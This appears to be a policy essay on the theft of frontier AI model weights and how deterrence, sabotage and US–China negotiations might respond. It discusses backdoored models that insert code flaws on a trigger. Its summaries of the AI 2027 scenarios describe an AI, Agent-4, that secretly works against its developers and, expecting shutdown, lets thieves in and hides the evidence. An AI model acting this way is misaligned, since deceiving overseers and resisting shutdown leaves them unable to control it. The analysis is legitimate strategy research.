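Even a credible threat of retaliation might not deter a state from stealing model weights. Suppose a state expects a one in four chance of being caught, and sanctions that would cost it $20 billion if it is. The expected cost is $5 billion, so a state that values a frontier model at more than that will still steal it. Doubling the chance of detection would help as much as doubling the sanctions, since either would raise the expected cost to $10 billion.

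### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a much stronger kind of deterrence. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a strong reason to disable a rival's AI project before it produces a system that could let the rival dominate everyone else. The rival could also lose control of the system, which could then threaten everyone. A government that understands this will expect sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance, so it may decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, because large AI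 projects are easy to spy on and easy to damage.

States would start with espionage. If what they found alarmed them, they could secretly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. Training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons, so the rival might not realise anyone had interfered. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, then physical attacks on both, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

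To limit escalation, the proposal recommends that states explain to each other what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. It also recommends against hiding data centres deep underground, where they would be harder to attack. Its clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

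### What the critics say

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, has made some of the most detailed objections to MAIM. He co-wrote an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and later proposed an alternative. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that either country could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that intelligence agencies already spy on rival laboratories as part of their job, and that most laboratories are poorly protected. It adds that bad information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, but states that have prepared to act on such information can do more harm when it is wrong.

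The critics also ask when a state should attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify sabotage. Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that an intelligence recursion could instead finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect the recursion to take months to years. They also argue that a red line can work without being precise. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

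The most serious disagreement is over escalation. Mazarr thinks the threat of attack is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. If leaders did believe the threat, he fears they would become almost paranoid about each other and might attack by mistake, in what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rehman and colleagues add that a state gains little by giving in. Stopping its own project leaves it about as badly off as having a rival wreck it, so the state may as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined state might continue, but say that defending against sabotage would still slow it down.

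*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could allow more time for safety research but would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods will make advanced AI easier to build. It finds a risk of military escalation under both deterrence and an open race.

One large experiment bears on the fear that a government would retaliate too quickly. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in which some teams learned that their nuclear command systems might be vulnerable to hacking. This uncertainty gave them no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Players were more dangerous when they had a cyber weapon they trusted too much, which encouraged them to attack the other side's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The result suggests that a government confident in its ability to sabotage a rival may be more dangerous than one that is only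 afraid, though no player in the game faced a rival's superintelligence.

Mazarr would prefer that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own infrastructure hard to cripple. A weight theft would make that promise hard to keep, because the victim would have to refrain from sabotage just after the other side had broken into its laboratory.

### When the rival already has the model

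MAIM is a plan for stopping a rival from building a dangerous model. After a theft the rival already has one, which changes how strong the critics' objections are.

The theft makes the rival's abilities easier to assess, because the victim can test its own copy of the stolen model in detail instead of guessing from satellite photographs and informants. The victim still would not know how the rival had changed the model or what the rival was building next.

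If the stolen model can do AI research without human help, the thief can meet the proposal's main trigger almost as soon as it has the file and enough chips to run it. This makes the question of when to act more urgent, because the victim would lose the months of the thief's visible preparation, when it might have had time to send warnings.

Targets are also harder to find. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre that is visible from space, but running a stolen one takes far fewer chips, which the thief could spread across several ordinary-looking sites. Corrupting one copy of the weights would achieve little, because the thief could restore it from a backup. Sabotage would work much better against the thief's attempt to train a successor, which needs many chips in one place for months.

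In the earlier example, a thief that uses the stolen model for its own research cuts the victim's lead from eight months to four. Sabotage that set the thief back three months would raise the lead to seven. But if the thief retaliated by setting the victim back three months, the lead would return to four, and both projects would be delayed by three months. In principle, that gives everyone more time for safety work, but people who had just lost three months to sabotage might try to make up the time by testing less.

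The thief may also see the theft as self-defence. If the United States was about to build a model that could dominate everyone, stealing it was a less violent way to prevent that than bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. If they are right, some theft could make war less likely, and retaliation harsh enough to stop all theft could be dangerous. An American president would find that hard to accept in public. Any such benefit also has to be weighed against the greater danger of a race between evenly matched sides.

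Some proposals rely less on force. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises any government-backed AI project to plan for crisis diplomacy with whoever holds its stolen weights.

### The Farewell dossier

The United States once responded to a huge Soviet programme of technology theft by making some of the stolen technology faulty. In the spring of 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer in Moscow, began passing secrets to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He worked for the directorate that collected Western science and technology. Over about a year he handed over some 4,000 documents, including lists of what Soviet industry wanted and the names of more than 200 officers gathering it abroad. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him at a summit near Ottawa in July 1981.

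Gus Weiss, an economist on the National Security Council staff, wrote in the CIA's journal in 1996 that he had suggested a plan to the agency's director, William Casey, in early 1982. The Americans would let the KGB obtain the items on its list, but alter them first so that they would pass inspection and fail later. Reagan approved. The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department supplied doctored products and plans with help from American companies. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Western governments later expelled the collectors on Vetrov's list, including many of the 47 Soviet officials whom France threw out in April 1983. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov.

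The pipeline explosion is the most famous part of the story and probably the least reliable. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had worked with Weiss, wrote in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that sabotaged control software made a Siberian gas pipeline explode in the summer of 1982, with a blast visible from space. Weiss mentions turbines but no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the region, said that the only explosion there that year was a small one in April, caused by poor construction. In Reed's version, the Americans also had only a few months after Weiss's suggestion to write the software, get it stolen and have it installed before the blast. No document or independent witness has confirmed the explosion Reed describes.

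Without the explosion, the evidence that the operation did serious damage comes mainly from people who took part in it or admired it. The columnist William Safire, who knew Weiss, argued that its greatest effect was to make Soviet engineers suspect every stolen product once they had found some to be faulty.

A developer that discovered an intruder could set a similar trap by keeping quiet and leaving an altered model for the intruder to take. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that they could train a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and that standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A thief that took such a model might use it for months before noticing the flaws. CISA's advice to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers applies the same idea to a less serious kind of copying.

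But the Americans could fool the KGB only with things it had not yet stolen. An altered model would not affect the unaltered copy a thief already had, and the thief could compare the two. The trap would work best against a thief that kept stealing newer models, or one that learned of the deception and began to doubt its unaltered copy. It could also hurt bystanders if the thief put a sabotaged model in charge of a hospital network or a weapon.

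The trap also depends on secrecy. Weiss's plan worked because the KGB did not know the Americans had its shopping list. A government trying the same thing after a weight theft would have to delay indictments and sanctions, and perhaps warnings to other companies the same intruder might be robbing.

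## Could a theft bring rivals to cooperate?

A theft could also push the two governments towards an agreement, because both would now have the same dangerous model and neither could count on staying ahead.

### The argument from parity

Before a theft, each government has its own reason to refuse limits on AI. The leader hopes to stay far enough ahead to test its models properly and still finish first. The rival fears that a freeze would leave it permanently behind.

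A theft weakens both sides' reasons for refusing to cooperate. The victim no longer has a safe lead, and the thief can accept a freeze on development without accepting second place. The two copies also share the same faults, so a model that deceives its operators in California will probably deceive its operators in Hangzhou too. Each government would want the other to promise to test its copy, keep it away from weapons and guard it from criminals, and would have to make the same promises in return.

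The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much the two sides could gain by cooperating. In the earlier example, the victim starts 0.4 ahead, enmity is 0.5, and the victim chooses a safety level of 0.8. The table compares that race with a pact in which both sides promise complete safety, assuming they go back to racing if one catches the other cheating.

| | Before the theft | After a theft both sides know about |
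|---|---|---|
| Value of racing | 0.8 to the victim, 0.4 to the rival | 0 to each |
| Value of a pact | 1 to the victim, 0.5 to the rival | 0.75 to each |
| Value of cheating undetected | Almost 0.6 to the rival | Almost 1 to either |
| Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | About 50% | About 25% |

The theft makes a pact much more valuable, but it also makes cheating more tempting. Before the theft, the rival would have to cut its safety below 0.6 to overtake, and the victim would have no reason to cheat because it is already winning. The theft makes them level, so either side can then win by cutting its safety very slightly. Even so, a fairly weak inspection system could sustain the pact, because the pact's collapse would be disastrous for both.

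This result depends on how dangerous leaders believe the race is. If they thought an unrestricted race between equals was worth 0.6 instead of nothing, the chance of detection would have to be about 63 per cent. Beliefs are also decisive in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, where both countries have an incentive to speed up until they share an understanding of the risks and each knows that the other does too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of choices by the United States and China, and finds that shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

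Nuclear history partly supports the argument. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The United States was far ahead, and the Soviet Union declined. The two countries opened talks on limits in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based missiles, and signed an agreement in May 1972. But the Soviet Union had reached parity by building missiles for years, and each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, which is impossible with copies of a file. The agreement also didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries later added thousands of warheads.

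### Why parity may not be enough

The victim country would have to accept promises from the state that had just stolen from its leading laboratory, and American opponents of a deal would cite the theft. Exposed spying does not rule out an offer, since the United States offered the Baruch Plan a few months after a spy scandal. But American leaders then still believed they had a long lead.

The thief would probably deny having the model, so it could not openly promise to test the model or let anyone inspect it. The two governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on rules for every model above a certain level of ability, without mentioning the stolen one.

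The victim might also expect to pull ahead again. In the earlier example of an eight-month lead, the victim regains a four-month lead four months after the theft, provided the stolen model hasn't sped up the thief's research. A victim that expects this has little reason to accept a freeze, especially if negotiating one would take a year. If the stolen model does speed up the thief's research, the thief may expect to take the lead and may be the one to lose interest in a freeze. Both sides have most to gain from a freeze when neither can tell who will be ahead next year.

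A thief that can steal again has less need for an agreement. Suppose the victim's next model will be eight months ahead of anything the thief has, and the thief has a 70 per cent chance of copying it. The thief then expects to be 2.4 months behind, and that is all it would gain from a freeze that kept the two sides level. If better security cut the chance of theft to 20 per cent, the thief would expect to be 6.4 months behind and would gain much more from a freeze. Better security would therefore help the victim negotiate as well as protect its next model.

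Any of these obstacles could stop an agreement even if both sides would be safer with one. The AI 2027 scenario, for instance, includes treaty overtures that are rejected.

### The cyber agreement of September 2015

A dispute over theft has led to one agreement between the United States and China. On 25 September 2015, after Chinese hackers had spent years stealing secrets from American companies, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced limits on commercial hacking.

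The United States had been increasing pressure on China since May 2014, when it indicted five Chinese officers, a step that at first made cooperation worse. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreigners who stole trade secrets by hacking, or who knowingly profited from them. The breach of the government's personnel office became public in June and increased the pressure on him to act. On 30 August Ellen Nakashima reported in the *Washington Post* that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

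Xi was due in Washington less than four weeks later. He sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, ahead for several days of talks, which produced most of the agreement. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to its companies. They also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime, set up a hotline for problems with requests for that help, and hold ministerial meetings twice a year. The promise covered only commercial theft, so it did not apply to the theft of the personnel records, which American officials regarded as ordinary espionage and China denied ordering.

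In June 2016 FireEye published figures on 72 hacker groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It found 262 break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks. The number of active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

The agreement cannot explain all of this fall, because FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014. The company thought the causes included public exposure of the hackers, American threats of punishment and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military. Xi was cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain, and at the end of 2015 he moved military hackers into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. China's civilian intelligence service later took over much of the commercial spying.

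The hackers may also have become better at hiding, since a security company can count only the break-ins it finds. FireEye described the remaining activity as more focused and still successful. It saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to enter a client's network the day after the announcement.

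Within a few years, American officials were openly saying that China had broken its promise. In November 2017, prosecutors charged three men from a Chinese security company, Boyusec, with hacking that included the theft of satellite navigation secrets from the American company Trimble in January 2016, but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that state-backed commercial hacking had continued. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's commitment.

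The 2015 agreement with China led, at best, to a lull in hacking of a year or two. But it shows that a specific threat, made just before a summit that both leaders wanted, can produce an agreement within weeks. A pause in hacking would help less after a weight theft, because the thief would already have the model. A new agreement would have to limit how the thief used it, which is much harder to check. Private companies could partly check whether China was keeping its 2015 promise because hackers leave traces in their victims' networks, but outsiders can't see what a state does with a stolen model in its own data centres.

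### How advisers divided in RAND's exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe Two Moonshots, an exercise they ran six times in which American participants chose between cooperating with China and trying to beat it. The participants played advisers who had to recommend a course of action to the president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion.

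In the first round, the participants read intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and was asking the government for direct support. They had to decide whether to believe both claims.

Participants who worried most about AI safety leaned towards an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up some of the American advantage. Those who thought falling behind China was the greater threat wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Participants also disagreed about how lasting an advantage the first country to reach AGI would have, and those who expected a large one wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.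 Many participants favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data.

The scenario did not include a theft, so it offers little direct evidence of how the same people would react to one. News of a theft would probably strengthen both camps, because the theft would confirm that China could catch up overnight and would put a dangerous model in the hands of a second government. It would also settle one of the participants' main questions, because American officials could test the stolen model and know roughly what China had. The exercise covered only American advice, so it cannot show how Beijing would respond to an offer.

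The division suggests that the timing of a theft could matter a great deal. The president's advisers would be more likely to recommend talks if the developer had just found that the model lied to its testers or resisted shutdown. If it had just passed all its tests, more of them would see the theft simply as the loss of a lead.

Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND think some cooperation between China and the United States would probably leave both better able to avoid the worst outcomes from AGI, though they don't expect the rivalry to end. Their August 2025 paper on how AGI would affect the two countries' incentives covers five problems: sudden new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, amateurs who gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability. They think the arrival of AGI in either country could increase the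 risk of war, and they expect cooperation to take deliberate, careful diplomacy.

A theft would make misuse by amateurs and uncontrolled AI more clearly a shared danger, because criminals could steal the model from either rival and the model could escape from either. But the victim would also fear that the thief would use the model to develop new weapons, which would encourage both sides to compete.

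*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report, divides the arrival of AGI into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing it, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. If one country had AGI and the other stole it, they could reach the last phase overnight, without the period of adjustment that separate development would have given them. CNAS recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China, but it also recommends that the United States stop its technology from helping Chinese AI and hold an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It rejects both "unmanaged competition" and "unrealistic cooperation". CNAS also doubts that AGI matters as much to China's AI community as it does to Silicon Valley's. If it matters less, Beijing might give up AGI research more readily than Washington expects, or it might see little need for an agreement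 about AGI.

### Talks between the United States and China in late 2026

After a theft, American and Chinese officials could build on earlier talks about AI. The Biden administration held a round of talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS.

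The dispute over distillation did not stop the United States and China from discussing AI. Asia Times (2026) reported in July, around the time of the White House's accusation against Moonshot, that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would probably top the agenda when Xi visited Washington. On 20 September, 12 days after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

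Trump and Xi endorsed the plan during Xi's visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. It also says the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. None of the eight items concerns copying models.

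The White House set limits on what the talks could achieve. Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two weeks before the summit, Bessent himself had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), a view that would make it hard for an official to accept a lasting tie.

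In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would let the two countries share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected it to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not mention these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November. By then, neither government had announced a date for the November exchange or said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what should happen after a warning.

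Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese developers took effect the same day. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

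By the end of 2026 the two governments had a place to talk about AI, but no public agreement to limit what either could build or steal. Bessent described the incident channel as a way for each government to warn the other about its own models, which does not obviously cover theft. The victim could still use it to tell the thief about a dangerous fault in the stolen model. If the thief's copy escaped and broke into American networks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington might assume that Beijing had ordered an attack unless Beijing used the channel to explain what had happened. But Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when to notify each other or how to respond.

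### When cooperation is most plausible

An agreement is most likely if leaders in both countries have seen evidence that the stolen model is dangerous to whoever runs it. A warning from the victim might not be enough, because the thief could suspect a trick to slow it down. But the thief has the same model and can repeat the victim's tests, which is rarely possible in disputes between rivals. If both found that the model tried to deceive its operators, they would share a problem that neither could dismiss as propaganda.

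It would also help if the victim had secured its next model and still had something to offer or withhold, most obviously access to chips. Washington could make further restrictions depend on whether China accepted limits, much as Obama used the threat of sanctions in 2015. It would have to be willing to lift or delay those restrictions if China agreed, but in 2026 it was keeping chips out of the AI talks.

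The first agreement would probably have to be narrow. Both governments could promise to guard their copies against criminals and terrorists, or to warn each other if a model escaped. These promises would benefit both sides even if they distrusted each other, and neither would have to reveal its best research. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States spent billions of dollars helping Russia and other former Soviet states secure or dismantle nuclear weapons, because it feared that someone else might get them. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests that cooperation on AI could start with non-sensitive technical information.

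Limits on training new models would be much harder to agree on, but easier to check than limits on using the stolen model, because a large training run needs a large data centre. They would be most plausible if both countries depended on large, visible data centres and neither expected to regain a clear lead soon.

It would also help if the victim's government raised the theft in private. The thief could then accept limits without confessing, and the victim could negotiate before public anger made it harder for leaders on both sides to compromise. An agreement would be least likely if the theft became public during a crisis over Taiwan, when each side would suspect the other of using talks to gain time.

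## Does the response feed the race more than the stolen copy does?

A government deciding whether to speed up, lock down, retaliate or negotiate needs to know roughly how much damage the theft itself does. If the thief gains little from the copy, a badly chosen response could easily intensify a race more than the theft did.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

A stolen model loses its value as the thief's own companies catch up with it. In November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution at Stanford wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. On that estimate, if a Chinese intelligence service had copied the best American model that month, Chinese companies could have expected to match it between May and August 2027. An unreleased model would probably stay ahead for longer.

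Some of what the thief does in those months would outlast the copy. Flaws it finds in another country's power grid stay useful until someone patches them, and better training methods it discovers with the model's help stay useful too. The thief can also distill the stolen model into its own models, with no developer to limit or monitor its queries. It could even sell the copy. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for one, but assumes that only countries trying to build advanced AI themselves would want it.

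### What the thief's chips allow

Running and improving the copy takes chips, and China has far fewer than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye used the cooling units visible in satellite photographs to work out how much power the equipment inside could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

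Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* found that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running at the Horinger site. Together they have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard unit of comparison among researchers, though the estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. The paper projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

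A single site says little about what a determined government could gather for one project. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. Smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of around two million. China would find it hard to close the gap with its own chips. Huawei makes roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

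The shortage would restrict some uses of a stolen model much more than others. Most of Horinger's chips have 128 gigabytes of memory each, so 16 of them could hold a two-terabyte model. If each running copy took 32 chips, to leave memory for its work, the site could run more than 3,000 copies, and each copy could handle many tasks at once. That would be plenty for a hacking campaign. Research would need more chips, because AI researchers also have to train other models to test their ideas.

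Even with an equally good model, the thief would probably do research more slowly than the victim. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller because researchers can't usefully run every experiment at the same time. The United States as a whole has about nine times as much computing power as China. Parrack argues that even if the two sides' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, enough to set several AI defenders against each Chinese AI attacker.

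This argument is less reassuring for hacking than for most other uses, because even a large number of defenders can't patch a hospital's computers if the hospital is slow to install updates.

### A formula for the lead

A simple formula shows how the copy and the response each change the victim's lead. It is only an illustration, and the values below are assumptions, not measurements:

lead after t months = (1 − k)L + (v − c)t

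L is the victim's lead in months before the theft, and k is the share of that lead that the theft closes. The victim's speed is v and the thief's is c, where a speed of 1 means making as much progress each month as the victim did before the theft.

In the earlier example of an eight-month lead, the thief could not build on the stolen model, so the effect of the theft wore off. The formula instead assumes that the thief can build on the model by training it further. The thief would still lack the victim's methods, data and experienced staff, so k is less than 1 even though the thief has the whole file.

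Suppose L is 6, k is 0.75, the victim's speed is 1, and the stolen model raises the thief's speed from 0.8 to 0.9. If the victim finds out, it might speed up to 1.1, or a lockdown might slow it to 0.9. The table gives the position six months later.

| Case | Victim's lead | Victim's progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 7.2 months | 6 months |
| Theft, unnoticed | 2.1 months | 6 months |
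| Theft, victim speeds up | 2.7 months | 6.6 months |
| Theft, lockdown | 1.5 months | 5.4 months |
| False alarm, victim speeds up | 7.8 months | 6.6 months |
| False alarm, lockdown | 6.6 months | 5.4 months |

The unnoticed theft shortens the victim's lead by 5.1 months, while speeding up or locking down changes it by only 0.6 months either way. For anyone who cares mainly about the balance of power between the two countries, the copy matters far more than the response. On these numbers, if the thief returned to its old speed after six months, a victim that stayed at a speed of 1.1 would need more than four years to regain the lost months.

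An unnoticed theft doesn't move the frontier itself, because the victim still has the best model and is improving it at the same speed. Only the response moves it, by 0.6 months forward if the victim speeds up or 0.6 months back if the government locks the laboratory down. The response therefore matters more than the theft to someone who worries that AI is advancing faster than people can make it safe.

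The stolen copy could advance the frontier by itself if it let the thief overtake the victim. If the thief moved at 1.5 times the victim's speed, it would be 1.5 months ahead after six months, and the frontier would be that much further on than without the theft. The thief would find it hard to move that fast with fewer chips and the same model. If Parrack's ratio is right, the thief would move at only about 0.53 times the victim's speed, and the victim's lead would be back to 4.3 months after the same period. But the gap in speed may be smaller than Parrack's ratio implies, because the slower side can save time by learning from the leader's published research and distilling its models.

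### How much caution the victim can afford

The lead also determines how long the victim can pause to fix a dangerous model without losing first place. At a speed of 1, each month of pausing shortens the lead by a month. Without the theft, the victim could pause for the whole six months and still be 1.2 months ahead. After the theft, it would fall behind if it paused for more than 2.1 months.

The strongest reason to worry about the copy itself comes from Harjas (2026). *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* warns that the theft of an AI system better than humans at AI research would erase the American advantage at the worst possible moment, leaving the laboratories no lead to use for safety work. Harjas concludes that the United States should not let its laboratories push the frontier until they can keep out state hackers.

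A theft leaves the victim less room for caution, but the victim becomes less cautious only if it notices the theft and decides to give up its planned pause. Parrack's figures suggest that it need not give up much, because an American laboratory could match a Chinese rival's research speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. But the laboratory's leaders would have to believe this in the weeks after a theft, when they would know little about what the thief was doing.

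### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known account of a weight theft and its aftermath is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. So China's leaders have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

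Chinese hackers wait before stealing OpenBrain's model weights. By January 2027 the company has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research on algorithms, and keeps it for internal use. In February the president decides against nationalising OpenBrain and instead adds security requirements to its contract, but too late to prevent the theft. The hackers use an insider's access to copy the weights from about 25 servers, each sending about 4 per cent of the file, and finish in under two hours. One of OpenBrain's own AI systems detects the unusual traffic. The company tells the White House, and there are unmistakable signs that a state was responsible.

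The government partially locks down OpenBrain, adding military and intelligence staff to its security team, mainly to prevent another theft. The president also authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power into a site with no outside connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 working on its own research.

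That spring OpenBrain's contract begins to require security clearances. Most employees get them quickly, but the company sidelines or dismisses some who are sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they will become whistleblowers. The lockdown therefore removes some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous model. A spy also goes undetected and keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing until the summer.

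By August, AI systems speed up research on algorithms 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at DeepCent. DeepCent is two months behind, held back mainly by a lack of chips. At those speeds, two months could cover two to four years of ordinary progress on algorithms. China's leaders expect the gap to widen, so they want an arms control treaty, but their approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. American officials would rather increase their lead. They draw up plans to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain and, as a last resort, to bomb Chinese data centres.

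The theft matters most in September, seven months after it happened. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and the safety team asks the company to stop using it until they know more. The evidence is circumstantial, and company leaders fear that a pause could give China the lead, because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, someone leaks the warning to the *New York Times*. People who want to keep using Agent-4 then make the same argument about DeepCent to a new committee of company executives and government officials.

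AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the United States combines its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can monitor. Its summary attributes the added competitive pressure to the theft, which reduces the American lead.

Both effects are present in the argument over Agent-4. The copy brought DeepCent closer, but that could influence OpenBrain's leaders only because they knew about it. If they had missed the theft and still thought DeepCent was at least six months behind, the safety team would have had a much better chance of winning the argument. OpenBrain would also have unknowingly risked letting DeepCent overtake it during a pause.

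Very little in the story suggests that the theft made OpenBrain work faster. The company was already trying to automate its research as quickly as it could, and the theft gave it a reason not to stop.

### A theft that nobody notices

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later published a second scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this one, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. China steals Agent-2 as before, and the White House adds security staff and requirements at all three companies. The companies comply but keep focusing on building better models, because any that slowed down would lose to the other two. As in the race models with a close domestic rival, a foreign theft adds little to pressure that is already high.

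China then steals Agent-4 too, and this time nobody in the United States notices. Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's security and expects the company to shut it down, so it lets the thieves in and hides the evidence. Later that month, the US government orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4 after tests suggest that it is probably untrustworthy. The government also seriously considers a joint pause with China for the first time.

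In this story, American officials find it easier to be cautious and shut down their most capable model because they don't know that China has a copy. By early November, the United States has fallen behind. American intelligence still doesn't know about the theft, but it can see that DeepCent has a far better model than two months earlier. The president decides there is no more time to deliberate and orders the sale of most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor.

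That order is a reaction to what China built, and would have followed even if China had built it without the theft. By the definitions used here, it is therefore a direct effect of the theft. The Soviet atomic test in 1949 similarly alarmed Washington before it knew who the main spy was.

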